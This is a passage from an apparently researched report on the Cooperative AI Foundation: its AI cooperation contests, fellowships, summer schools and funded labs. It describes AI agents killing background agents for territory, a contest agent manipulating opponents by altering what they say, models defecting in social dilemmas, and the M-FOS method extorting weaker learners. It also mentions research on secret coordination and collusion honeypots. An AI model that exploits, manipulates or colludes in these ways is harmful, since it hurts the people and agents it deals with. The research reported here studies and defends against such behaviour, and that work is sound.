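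Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents badly off, especially when the teams had written rules by hand. In one recorded game, two focal agents kill the only background agent and then share the territory. The organisers had not planned for programmers who would exploit the difference between focal and background agents, because they had expected teams to use reinforcement learning and assumed that trained agents would not exploit it.

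Averaging scores across games was also a problem because it could rank an uneven team above a consistent one. A team that scored 2.5, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.3 would average 1.15 and beat a team that scored 1.1 in every game. The top two teams excelled in a few games and did very badly in others.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later labelled each scenario with the cooperative skills it seemed to require, then used statistics to infer each entry's skills from its results across scenarios. The top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required no cooperative skill, and some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities. These results depend on the labels, which Tešić and colleagues say need improvement. Several of the researchers had also worked on the contest, so they had no obvious reason to make it look worse than it was.

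Eight teams beat the best baseline, and some of them had trained their agents, so reinforcement learning had become better at earning rewards among unfamiliar agents. The scores could not show how much of that success came from cooperation.

The organisers concluded that future contests should use more varied test scenarios, rank teams on each game separately, and measure how entries affect the other agents.

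### The Concordia contest of 2024

The next contest replaced video games with Concordia, DeepMind's software for simulating social situations in text. Agents propose actions, and a language model called the *game master* determines what happens, like the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game.

All the agents in the official evaluation ran on the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants wrote the surrounding code, which determined what an agent remembered and what it considered before acting. The organisers also limited how often an agent could call the model, so that richer teams could not gain an advantage by paying for more calls.

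Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five environments:

| Environment | What the agents have to do |
|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Choose the same pub as their friends, although they prefer different ones and some may be closed |
| Haggling | Agree on the price of fruit |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep working and get paid that day |
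| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders, and keep their own villagers happy |
| Reality Show | Talk, then play a series of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma |

The organisers gave each agent a life story and a personality that its designer could not see in advance, and varied the time, place and number of players. This made it harder for entrants to write a separate set of rules for each environment, as Marlshmallows had.

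The organisers evaluated the 25 final entries in two stages. They first ran the entries in 14 held-out scenarios with background agents, including altruists, stubborn agents and agents that cooperated only if others did. A language model helped turn the outcomes into scores. The top five entries then played with each other and with a baseline called the "rational agent".

Scores from different environments, such as a fruit negotiation and a strike, are not directly comparable, so the organisers ranked entries by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. Elo depends on which of two entries does better, not by how much. This largely dealt with the averaging problem from Melting Pot, because a huge score in one environment could no longer make up for poor results elsewhere. Under the standard formula, a lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to about a 64% chance of doing better.

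The organisers still ranked each entry by its own results, without fully adopting their lesson about other agents' welfare. They tried to choose scenarios in which an agent could do well only by cooperating, so the quality of the ranking depends on the choice of scenarios.

### Who won, and by how much

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* (March 2025), 197 people took part and made 878 submission attempts. Fifteen of the 25 final entries beat the highest baseline. This is a larger share than the eight of 23 in Melting Pot, but the baselines were different and many of the leads were small. When Smith and colleagues allowed for chance, only five entries were reliably better than the rational agent.

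| Agent | Main idea | Elo, first stage | Elo, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | Look for common ground without forgetting one's own profit | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | Work out how the situation and the other agents operate, then reason with game theory | 1577 | 1538 |
| Loss-aversion agent | Choose the action with the smallest expected loss | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | Consider other agents' states of mind and avoid risks | 1566 | 1476 |
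| Rational agent (baseline) | | 1477 | 1459 |
| Megamind | Switch between several "expert" personalities | 1588 | 1433 |

Taehun Cha, a doctoral candidate at Korea University, won with an agent that had come fourth in the first stage. Megamind fell from first place to last, behind the baseline, when the finalists played each other in the second stage. Three other ways of counting the second-stage results put Megamind fourth and the baseline last, but all gave the same top three.

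The change in order fits the idea that an agent's success depends on its partners. It could also be partly chance, because the leaders were close in the first stage. Megamind's 24-point lead over Cha's agent gave it only about a 53% chance of doing better.

### Where the language-model agents failed

The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Agents scored nearly 90% of the maximum in one scenario but less than half in most.

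Before the contest, Smith and colleagues had labelled each environment with the skills they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in environments where agents had to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour. Skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best entries and the baseline. The lowest-scoring entries were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

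The contest is better evidence that agents did poorly overall than of which skill they lacked, because it had only five environments. Four were labelled "persuasion", so a low persuasion score could simply mean that haggling was easier than the rest. Only Reality Show was labelled "convention following", so that skill cannot be separated from whatever else made the environment hard.

The logs also show more basic failures. Agents lost track of their goals, made selfish choices, or said one thing and did another. Smith and colleagues attribute many of these problems to the underlying model, which sometimes produced nothing relevant. Several entrants also reported scoring much higher in the development phase than in the final, a sign that they had tuned their agents too closely to the practice scenarios.

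Programming skill seems to have mattered more than knowledge of cooperation. Among the 20 of 25 teams that answered a survey after the contest, self-rated programming skill correlated strongly with a higher finish (0.81). Self-rated skill in game theory correlated weakly with a lower finish. The exact figures are unreliable with so few teams, but a contest that requires unfamiliar software will partly measure how well people handle software. Entrants also had to cope with errors in the tutorial and a change to the evaluation model halfway through.

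Some entrants again tried to identify particular opponents. One agent, Secret AIgent, looked for copies of itself to cooperate with, and another, Sherlock, tried to detect colluders. They finished 20th and 23rd out of 26, counting the baseline. Recognizing opponents had helped win the Melting Pot contest, but it was either less useful in Concordia or harder to do in conversation.

### The incentive to be spiteful

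The foundation had announced no third contest by September 2026, according to its *Blog*. In July, however, it published a proposal for how to run one, *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, in which the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld argues that ranking entrants gives them a reason to hurt each other.

Suppose two entrants, P and Q, have 5 points each. P can take an action that lowers its own score by 1 point and Q's by 3. If it does, P ends with 4 points and Q with 2. Both are worse off, but P has moved from a tie to first place.

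Organisers could avoid this by paying entrants in proportion to their points, since P would then lose money by harming Q. Oesterheld considers this impractical because it would reward people merely for entering, and an entry fee to prevent that might bring the contest under gambling law. Organisers also cannot control prestige, which often matters more than money. The political scientist Robert Axelrod gave no cash prizes in his Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, yet the winning strategy, tit-for-tat, and its author received much attention.

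Oesterheld's solution is to randomly divide the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only against members of the other group, and the organisers rank it only against members of its own. To test this on the example, we can add two more entrants, R and S, with 3.5 points each, and assume for simplicity that the division itself does not change anyone's score.

| Entrant | Group | Score if P does no harm | Score if P harms Q |
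|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| R | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Q | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| S | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In a single ranking, harming Q would still move P from joint first to sole first. With two groups, P comes first in Group 1 whether or not it harms Q, so it gains nothing from Q's loss. If R had 4.5 points, harming Q would drop P to second. The method needs at least four entrants because with only P and Q, each would win a group of one.

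The method has drawbacks. With 40 entrants, each would face 20 opponents instead of 39, which would increase the random error in its average score by about 40%. Outsiders could also undo the separation by running all the programs against each other and publishing a single ranking. Oesterheld suggests that organisers could make this harder by releasing less information, but that would conflict with the Concordia contest's rules, which allowed organisers to withhold prizes from entrants who kept their code private.

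Spite matters less as a contest grows, because a randomly chosen opponent is less likely to be a close rival. It can still matter in a large contest if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other. Oesterheld also expects spite to matter little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where players have few ways to hurt each other without losing much themselves, and more in complex games.

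This problem did not arise in the Melting Pot contest or the first stage of Concordia, where entrants' agents met only the organisers' agents. It did arise in Concordia's second stage, where six agents played with each other and the organisers ranked them against each other. Smith and colleagues do not report that spite affected the result, and entrants had to submit their agents before they knew who the finalists would be. But one entrant described the setting as "zero-sum" and built an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning by repeating and altering what they said.

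Oesterheld's method removes the reason to hurt others for its own sake, but it gives entrants no reason to help them. The Melting Pot winner attacked background agents to gain territory, not to lower their rank, so using two separate groups would not have changed its behaviour. The organisers concluded after the contest that they would also have to count the other agents' rewards to discourage such attacks.

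### Recruitment

The foundation's main goal for the Concordia contest was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models. Its second goal was to find out which designs cooperate best. It therefore seems fair to judge the contest partly by who it attracted.

The contest drew people from outside the foundation's usual circle. Entrants included students in China, South Korea and Britain, and a team from the Colombian bank Bancolombia and a university in Bogotá. The second-placed entrant had no institutional affiliation. Some of the teams had met at a hackathon that the foundation organised with Apart Research, an AI safety group. Contestants received $33,000 in computing support, but 14 teams told the organisers that a lack of computing power had held them back.

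Some Concordia entrants were already established in the field, including Stone, who had spoken at the 2020 workshop. An agent that appears to come from his research group finished sixth in the first stage.

It is harder to tell how many entrants stayed in the field. Nine Melting Pot entrants became co-authors of the contest report, which gave them a publication at NeurIPS and a link to the organisers. Neither contest report covers what the other entrants did next, and the Concordia survey was about how people had built their agents. Even if only a handful of the 73 Melting Pot teams kept working on cooperation, that might be a good return on the foundation's grant to MIT, but nobody has published the numbers needed to check.

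The software has lasted longer than the contests. DeepMind released a second version of Concordia in August 2025, and researchers can rerun the 2024 entries because the organisers published their code.

### People, and more capable models

Neither contest included human partners, although coordination between people and AI was a main subject of the 2021 workshop. An agent that cooperates with programmed altruists and hoarders may still fail with people, who misunderstand, change their minds and hold grudges for reasons no designer anticipated. Concordia also left out nonverbal communication.

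The results are also dated. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are far less likely to lose track of a negotiation. That should remove some of the failures in Concordia, but newer models won't necessarily cooperate more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (September 2026) reports that recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas played only once, with or without extended reasoning.

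Those models may have understood the game, since defecting in a single round maximizes a player's own payoff. Neither contest was designed to separate capabilities from propensities, a distinction the foundation's 2025 grant call later made, so a low score could reflect a lack of either the ability or the inclination to cooperate.

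## Summer schools, fellowships and retreats

Between 2023 and 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation held four summer schools, chose 30 PhD fellows in two rounds and invited senior researchers to at least three retreats. These programmes are a form of *field-building*, which is spending meant to increase a research area's people, tools and institutions rather than to produce any single result. Several young researchers have moved from one programme to the next and kept working on cooperation. But most fellows had begun their doctorates before the foundation chose them, and the foundation has published little about what summer school attendees did afterwards.

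The trustees' 2024 strategy contains three separate aims for this work, and each needs its own test of success.

| Aim | Main programmes | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Bring newcomers into the field | Online course; early summer schools | People work on cooperation who would otherwise have done something else |
| Support researchers who have already started | PhD fellowship; MATS, PIBBSS and Cape Town programmes; 2026 summer school | They do more or better work, or stay longer |
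| Connect senior researchers | Retreats; AI for Institutions workshop | They start joint projects or change their priorities |

### Four summer schools

Each school lasted four or five days and combined lectures with time for participants to present their own research. The table draws on the foundation's accounts and its write-ups of the last two schools, *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) and *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026).

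| | London 2023 | Santa Cruz 2024 | Marlow 2025 | Toronto 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 16–19 July | 19–23 June | 9–13 July | 3–7 August |
| Participants | About 50 | 46 | Over 65 | 45 |
| Student fee | £249 | $350 | £250 | £275 |
| Intended for | Students and early-career professionals in AI and related subjects | The same | The same, with sociology and economics named | People already studying or working in cooperative AI |
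| Emphasis | Game theory and learning agents | The same, with some law and social norms | Democracy, security and evaluation | Law, institutions, evaluation and projects |

The fees include a hotel room and most meals, and the Cooperative AI Foundation waives them for people whose institutions cannot pay. The fees cover very little of the cost. In 2024 the foundation spent £249,931 on events and received £7,038 in event funding.

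The biggest change in the summer school was that it began as an introduction to the field and became mainly a meeting for people already in it. In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation asked for a basic grounding in AI and mathematics, and gave priority to people with the strongest evidence of interest if there were too many applicants. Most participants in 2024 had just started a PhD in a related subject or hoped to start one soon. Applicants for the Toronto school had to submit their own writing on cooperative AI or a closely related topic. The Foundation's *Summer School 2026* describes the school as an "advanced programme" and directs people without such work to the online course first.

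### From foundations to projects

Most of the London lecturers worked on game theory or multi-agent reinforcement learning. The Santa Cruz programme was still largely technical, although it included Gillian Hadfield, the trustee who studies law and social norms.

The Marlow school covered a much wider range of topics. Audrey Tang talked about online deliberation in Taiwan, which had produced the idea of slowing connections to servers that host fake adverts instead of censoring them. Nora Ammann spoke about *gradual disempowerment*, the risk that AI will slowly displace people from decisions at every level without any sudden leap in its abilities. Michael Wellman spoke about how to evaluate an agent whose environment consists of other agents, which is hard because they adapt to it and to each other. In his approach, meta-game analysis, researchers treat the choice of agent as a move in a larger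 game. They run the available agents against each other, record the payoffs, and work out which agents people would choose given what everyone else is using.

In Toronto, three of the seven talks concerned norms, law and institutions. Noam Kolt, a law professor, asked whether powerful AI systems would comply with legal obligations and what it would mean for the rule of law if they did not. Nisarg Shah, who had also lectured in London and Santa Cruz, this time described how language models can write new proposals that bridge groups who disagree, instead of choosing from a fixed list.

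The programme still included theory, with Caspar Oesterheld discussing *equilibrium selection*, the problem that a game may have several stable outcomes and the agents may fail to settle on the same one. For example, if two agents can split $100 in any way they both accept, a 50–50 split and a 60–40 split are both stable, but if one agent insists on $60 and the other on $50, both get nothing. One response is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves everyone at least as well off whichever outcome the agents would have reached. In the epidemic example, both countries could tell their AI systems to bargain exactly as before but to replace any blockade with a symbolic one. The difficulty is getting the systems to take a symbolic blockade as seriously as a real one, because otherwise they would bargain differently.

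Participants spent the second half of the Toronto week on team projects. Each team wrote down how its project was supposed to lead to a benefit, looked for flaws in the plan and presented a proposal. The winning team asked whether changing what agents know in a bargaining game could produce safe Pareto improvements. Participants at Marlow had also worked on projects, but the foundation gave project work more time in Toronto.

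### The PhD fellowship

The Cooperative AI Foundation put its plans for a fellowship on hold in 2023 and launched the fellowship in autumn 2024. The trustees reported 150 applications in the accounts, but *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) gives 177. The higher figure is probably right, because the foundation later described 240 applications as a 35% increase, which fits 177 but not 150.

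| | 2025 cohort | 2026 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 150 or 177 | 240 |
| Fellows | 16 | 14 |
| Success rate | 9–11% | 6% |

Staff judged 30% of the first round's applications relevant and high-quality, and roughly one in three of those applicants got a place. Eight of the 16 fellows became "scholars" with full funding, and the other eight became "affiliates", who received the other benefits.

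According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), every fellow gets yearly budgets for conferences, computing, wellbeing and productivity, as well as travel to the foundation's events and a chance to work with its researchers. Scholars also get up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years. The foundation wrote that the 2026 scholars ranked in the top 1% of applicants, which, taken literally, would mean two or three scholars, compared with eight the year before.

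The foundation recorded £278,142 (about $353,000) for the fellowship in 2024. If the first eight scholars had the same terms as the 2026 scholars, that amount would cover one year of their living expenses and leave each of the 16 fellows about $2,000 for their other budgets. The full cost of the first cohort could therefore be much higher.

The fellows' projects have followed the foundation's move from encouraging cooperation to controlling it. In the 2026 cohort, one fellow is looking for the circuits in AI models that let agents coordinate secretly. Another is building a test environment with "honeypot" agents, which invite other agents to collude so that researchers can see which ones accept. But several other fellows study how AI can help groups of people deliberate and reach agreement.

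The fellowship is best at supporting existing researchers. At least 21 of the 30 fellows were already doctoral students when the foundation announced them. Nine, including six in the first cohort, had a supervisor who had received one of the foundation's research grants. This overlap is unsurprising, since good supervisors attract good students, but these students already had an adviser and a research group working on cooperation. The fellowship probably brought few of them into the field, though the money may have let them work faster or choose bolder topics.

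Chandler Smith, a member of the first cohort, was a research engineer at the foundation when it announced the awards. Both staff and outside experts had assessed the applications, which reduces the risk of favouritism, but the foundation did not explain in the announcement how it had handled Smith's application.

### MATS, PIBBSS and Cape Town

The foundation also pays for places in other organisations' programmes. In July 2025 it described two such partnerships. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, applies ideas from biology and the social sciences to AI risk and has a cooperative AI track. Aron Vallinder's study of how norms evolve among language-model agents came from that track.

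The foundation's 2024 accounts record £54,544 for MATS and £14,533 for PIBBSS. The MATS payment is about $69,000, twice the $34,147 that the foundation lists for its two scholars, Jinyeop Song and Zora Che, so the listed sum may be the cost of each scholar. These partnerships and the PhD fellowship made up a third of the foundation's grant spending that year.

A larger partnership followed in South Africa. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, posted in June 2026, reports on a three-month programme in Cape Town, which ended in April. AI Safety South Africa, a local nonprofit, ran it for ten fellows. About one applicant in 100 won a place, which implies around 1,000 applications, four times as many as for the PhD fellowship. One reason may be that applicants did not need a place on a doctoral programme. Another is the funding,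 which the listing *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* gives as $3,000 a month plus accommodation, workday meals and travel support.

Stipends for ten people over three months come to $90,000. The foundation had pledged $100,000 on condition that the organisers raise another $35,000, according to their Manifund crowdfunding page, *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. The organisers said there that the condition would probably be waived. Two other funders of AI safety work contributed, and a computing company supplied processors.

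Oscar Duys and Joseph Low used the time to build Habermolt, a tool for testing whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a debate. Omer Abead developed a benchmark that tests whether agents know when to share private information with other agents. Akash Kundu studied how agents might cooperate because they know they are similar.

The fellows came from eight countries, only two of them African (South Africa and Sudan). The programme may have done more for Africa through its staff and local events. Claude Formanek, a Cape Town doctoral student and 2025 PhD fellow, was its research manager, and more than 80 guests came to the closing event. In March the organisers held a workshop at Stellenbosch University with the university's Policy Innovation Lab, a research group that wants South Africa to have a larger role in AI safety.

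### The online course and the seminars

As the summer school became more advanced, the online course replaced it as the introduction to the field. The course began in 2024 as a reading curriculum, which the foundation used to prepare summer school participants. Impact Academy India used part of it in a course on AI safety careers.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI* describes the taught version of the course, which lasts eight weeks, takes about five hours a week, and includes a 90-minute discussion group led by someone who works in the field. The course starts with an introduction to cooperative AI, then covers game theory and mixed-motive settings, followed by subjects such as large systems of agents and AI for human cooperation. It ends with how research can backfire and how to choose a problem. Participants need little background beyond being comfortable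 reading academic papers. They have included a software engineer, a freelance journalist and a doctoral student in economics.

The course takes around 40 hours and requires no travel. It could reach many more newcomers than a school with 45 places.

The seminars suit people who already know the subject. In 2022 the speakers presented research questions such as how to measure an agent's social skills and how robots can learn from people. At least five of them later taught at a summer school, so the series seems to have helped the foundation find its lecturers. The foundation also puts recordings of summer school lectures on YouTube.

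### Retreats and the AI for Institutions workshop

The retreats last about three days and are invitation-only. The foundation sets new aims for each one and chooses the guests accordingly. About 30 people attended in July 2023 and 38 in Santa Cruz in 2024. The 2025 retreat was in Britain.

In the foundation's survey after the 2024 retreat, a majority of respondents said the event had led to new projects or collaborations, and a "clear majority" said it had helped them clarify their research priorities. The foundation did not publish the percentages or name the projects. A majority of 38 people could mean 20 or 35, and some project ideas may have been abandoned within a few months.

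At the 2025 retreat, participants helped with Tilli's list of agent properties. They also discussed what success would look like if AI helped people cooperate, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *What Would Success Look Like?* recounts. In one vision, national policies regularly win the approval of a large majority because they reflect values that most citizens share. The participants noticed that some features of this future, such as high political engagement, would have to exist before the AI tools could succeed, but would also result from their success. They concluded that progress would have to come in small, repeated steps.

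In April 2023, the foundation ran a workshop on AI for institutions with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies how groups make decisions about new technology. About 25 people from universities and companies took part. According to the foundation, the workshop led to a website of "project cards", short proposals that other researchers could take up. It is unclear how many they have taken up. The foundation has continued to work on the subject, funding research on collective decisions, appointing Tang to its board and adding democracy to the summer school programme.

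### What a survey can show

The foundation reported that 74% of attendees at the Santa Cruz summer school (34 of 46) said it had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Its write-ups of the Marlow and Toronto schools give no comparable figure.

This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence about careers. The Cooperative AI Foundation chose these people partly for their motivation, one of five selection criteria listed in its *Summer School 2024*, so many of them would probably have gone into the field anyway. People also tend to answer generously after several days as guests among friendly colleagues, and their enthusiasm can fade once they return to a supervisor with other plans. High approval is common at such events. At a different AI summer school, an average of 95.5% of respondents over four years said they would recommend it, according to The AI Education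 Foundation's *Trustees' Annual Report & Financial Statements* (2024). The question was different, so the two percentages cannot be used to rank the schools.

The evidence on the schools' effect lacks a comparison group. Suppose that 50 people attend a school and 50 equally strong applicants narrowly miss a place. Three years later, 30 of the attendees and 25 of the others are working on cooperation. The attendees' success rate would be 60%, but the school would have made the difference for only about five people. In groups this small, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The same gap of ten percentage points would be just large enough to distinguish from chance with 200 people in each group, roughly the combined attendance of the four schools.

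A summer school could still be good value if it produced only five extra researchers. If the foundation spent its whole 2024 events budget on the summer school and the retreat, it spent about £3,000 on each of the 84 participants. At that rate, a school for 50 people would cost £150,000, or £30,000 for each extra researcher, well below the most that a single PhD scholar can receive. This estimate depends on the figure of five, which is invented, and the foundation has no real figure to replace it.

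The foundation could get a comparison group for its summer schools fairly easily. The 2024 and 2025 schools received many more applications than they had places. The foundation could admit the strongest applicants as usual, draw lots among the borderline ones, and ask those who won and lost the draw a few years later what they were working on. For the PhD fellowship, a rough comparison group already exists. About 45 applications passed the first assessment in the 2024 round and 16 led to a place, leaving around 29 good applicants whose later careers the foundation could look up online. They were presumably somewhat weaker than the winners, so the comparison would tend to make the fellowship look more effective than it is.

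Later surveys would help even without a comparison group. Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI*, a review of another network-building programme, recommends contacting participants three to six months after an event, when they know which conversations led to something. Organizational Mycology's *Evaluation of the 2025 Hertz Summer Workshop* combined surveys, interviews and observation before, during and after the event, which was run by the Hertz Foundation, an American charity. Later surveys would suit the retreats especially well, because evaluators could check after a year whether a joint project exists.

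Application numbers are weak evidence of interest in cooperative AI specifically, because interest in AI careers was growing quickly everywhere. The foundation took the 35% rise in fellowship applications as a sign of "rapidly growing interest" in cooperative AI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* records a more than hundredfold increase in applications to its main fellowship over three years, an average of more than fourfold a year, which makes the 35% rise look modest.

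### What became of participants

The known outcomes are for individuals, and most are good. Chandler Smith was a MATS scholar under Jesse Clifton, then joined the foundation as a research engineer and became first author of the report on the Concordia contest. Zora Che held a MATS place that the foundation paid for, then received a PhD fellowship. Ratip Emin Berker, another fellow from the 2025 cohort, helped mentor the researchers in Cape Town.

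The prizes at the Toronto school followed the same pattern, with the foundation giving awards or honourable mentions to eight people, six of whom had already been its PhD or Cape Town fellows. Formanek won the poster prize for work on evaluations and datasets for agents that learn social behaviour from recorded data. Duys and Low presented their research on delegating deliberation to AI representatives, a few months after showing Habermolt in Cape Town.

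Some attendees stay in the field and move from learning to teaching and publishing, so the foundation's attendance figures count some people several times. The four schools filled just over 200 places, but fewer than 200 different people may have attended. Announcements name people who stayed, but not those who left for another field after a summer school.

Contacts may matter as much as lectures. One participant in the Marlow school wrote in *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* that the community had made the strongest impression, because so many people were pursuing similar ideas. Such a community could be valuable to someone who is the only person in their department working on cooperation, and a question about motivation would measure only part of that benefit.

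Less is known about newcomers than about any other group. An economist or engineer who discovers the field through the online course and moves into it would be a clearer gain than a doctoral student who was already working on cooperation. The foundation has given examples of people who took the course, but has not said how many finished it or what they did next.

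## The universities, companies and public bodies that took up the work

An organisation can take up a research agenda in four ways, and each is evidence of something different.

- **Using the name.** A group calls its work cooperative AI. This costs nothing, so it may only be a new label for old work.
- **Accepting the money.** A group takes one of the foundation's grants. The work gets done, but the group may drop it when the grant ends.
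- **Sharing people.** A group's employee serves as a trustee or adviser of the foundation. This may reflect one person's interests more than the employer's.
- **Working on the same questions independently.** A group spends other money on them. This is the best evidence that outsiders find the questions important, but the weakest evidence that the foundation persuaded them.

| | Name | Money | People | Independent work |
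|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL, Carnegie Mellon | In its title | $500,000 from the foundation | Its director is an adviser | Its best-known ideas date from before the grant |
| FLAIR, Oxford | Not in its title | £166,370 from the foundation | Its head is an adviser | Its head published the central idea in 2018 |
| Google DeepMind | Its researchers helped coin it | None; it now funds research alongside the foundation | Two trustees and three advisers | Research, software and a workshop, from 2019 on |
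| ARIA | Not in its programme's title | None; it now funds research alongside the foundation | No trustees or advisers | A programme of nearly £50 million |

### Carnegie Mellon and programs that read each other

Carnegie Mellon University recruited Vincent Conitzer from Duke to lead the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which started with $500,000 from the foundation and $3 million directly from the foundation's funder. That $3.5 million almost equals the combined value of all 17 grants the foundation had published by July 2025. Because most of the money came from the funder, the lab could probably have opened without the foundation's share.

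*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) sets out the research programme. It begins with an example in which two agents can fail their users even though they want nearly the same thing as those users. The agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. Users get the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is the quality that users get, plus a bonus. The agent that chose the lower number gets a bonus of 4 points, or each gets 2 if they tie.

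If both agents choose a quality of 7, each gets 9 points. Either agent can get 10 by dropping to 6, so it does. The other then does best by choosing 5, and so on until both choose 0 and get 2 points each. The same thing happens if quality can go up to 1,000, where the bonus of 4 is tiny by comparison. Aligning each agent almost perfectly with its users is therefore not always enough for a good outcome.

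Conitzer and Oesterheld then review possible remedies, from those that suit people to those that suit only software. Repeated play often helps, but it can be a fragile solution. In an earlier study of players on a social network, Conitzer and a colleague found that a gradual change in conditions could suddenly cause all the players to stop cooperating. Another remedy is a kind of disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options, each checking the other's last step before taking its own. Copies of the same program might also cooperate because each expects the other to decide as it does, although philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason.

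The lab's most distinctive subject is what happens when programs can read each other's code. Suppose two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent on climate change at 2 points. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 points and, to keep the example simple, does not care about the other town. The payoffs, in thousands of points, make this a Prisoner's Dilemma:

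| | Fund 2 gives to climate | Fund 2 cleans its own streets |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1 gives to climate** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **Fund 1 cleans its own streets** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

Suppose each fund hands the decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code. The simplest cooperative program gives to climate only if the other program is identical to it. If both funds use this program, neither gains by switching, because the other's program would detect the difference and fund street cleaning instead. But cooperation fails if the programs differ by even one line, as they normally would.

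A program can instead run the other one to see what it will do, but if both programs do this, each waits for the other and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that gives to climate 1% of the time without running its opponent, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each runs the other in a chain. Each link has a 1% chance of ending the chain by giving to climate, so the chain ends after about 100 links on average, and each program copies that choice back along the chain.

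The program is also hard to exploit. A fund that always cleans its own streets gets 30,000 points plus a 1% chance of another 20,000, for an expected total of 30,200. Cooperating would have earned it 40,000. A fund that cooperates some of the time scores somewhere in between.

To use this in practice, a company would have to give a rival a working copy of its agent, which few would do willingly. Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that the theory assumes rational designers who pick the right program, and does not explain how an agent could learn the approach itself.

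Oesterheld had the idea two years before the foundation made its first grant, so the lab mostly continued existing research. The foundation's money gave that research a permanent lab, named after the field. The grant was due to end in 2025, but the lab has continued. Carnegie Mellon University's page *Vincent Conitzer* lists him as the lab's director and as head of technical AI engagement at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Oesterheld was still at Carnegie Mellon in July 2026, when the foundation published his proposal for contests without spite.

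### Oxford and the shaping of opponents

The foundation's grant to the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) funded one position, for Christian Schroeder de Witt, who became the new lab's first postdoctoral researcher. Jakob Foerster's group studies how agents learn when others are learning too.

An ordinary learning agent treats the other players as part of its surroundings. In *opponent shaping*, an agent accounts for how its actions affect what the others learn. Foerster and several colleagues published an early version, called LOLA, in 2018. It was one of the first learning methods to produce tit-for-tat, but it needs a mathematical model of the opponent and looks only one learning step ahead.

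In 2022 Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and two colleagues introduced Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which needs no such model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains that M-FOS treats a long series of games as one bigger game. Each move in the bigger game is a strategy for the next small game, and the aim is the highest total score over the whole series. M-FOS learns by trial and error which strategies push the opponent's learning in a useful direction.

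The researchers tested it on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players serve one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves three years. These are the average sentences per round:

| M-FOS plays against | M-FOS serves | The opponent serves |
|---|---|---|
| Another M-FOS agent | 1.01 years | 1.01 years |
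| An ordinary learner | 0.51 years | 2.14 years |
| LOLA | 0.73 years | 2.09 years |

M-FOS cooperates with agents like itself and exploits all others. An ordinary learner playing against it does worse than if both players always defected, because the learner changes its strategy too slowly to keep up.

The researchers then gave M-FOS a stronger opponent, which could see M-FOS's next strategy and work out the best reply. M-FOS still served only 0.71 years per round. It used what game theorists call *extortion*, answering every defection with a defection but repaying cooperation only most of the time. For example, if the opponent always cooperates and M-FOS cooperates seven times in ten, M-FOS serves 0.7 years per round and the opponent serves 1.6. The opponent keeps cooperating because it would serve two years per round if it always defected.

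The foundation had therefore helped pay for a method that, by default, extorts weaker players. It had chosen to fund the post in 2021, before it adopted the principle of differential progress. The article defends the research by comparing it to computer security, where experts look for weaknesses so that others can fix them. It also describes a version of M-FOS that tries to raise the average result of all players. This version led every opponent in the tests to full cooperation, so the technique can do harm or good depending on its goal.

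The comparison with computer security is only partly convincing. A software company can usually close a security hole once it knows about it, but the proposed defences against extortion are less certain. One is to use a more powerful shaping method than the opponent's, which, as the article acknowledges, would favour whoever can afford the most computing power. Some people accept a loss to punish an extorter, but none of the artificial opponents learned to do this, except possibly M-FOS itself.

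The immediate danger was small because M-FOS needs a great many practice games against its opponent, and the Prisoner's Dilemma requires a far simpler strategy than any real negotiation. Other researchers have since made opponent shaping more practical. The essay *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* describes a later method, Advantage Alignment, as achieving much the same effect with a simpler calculation that takes less computing power.

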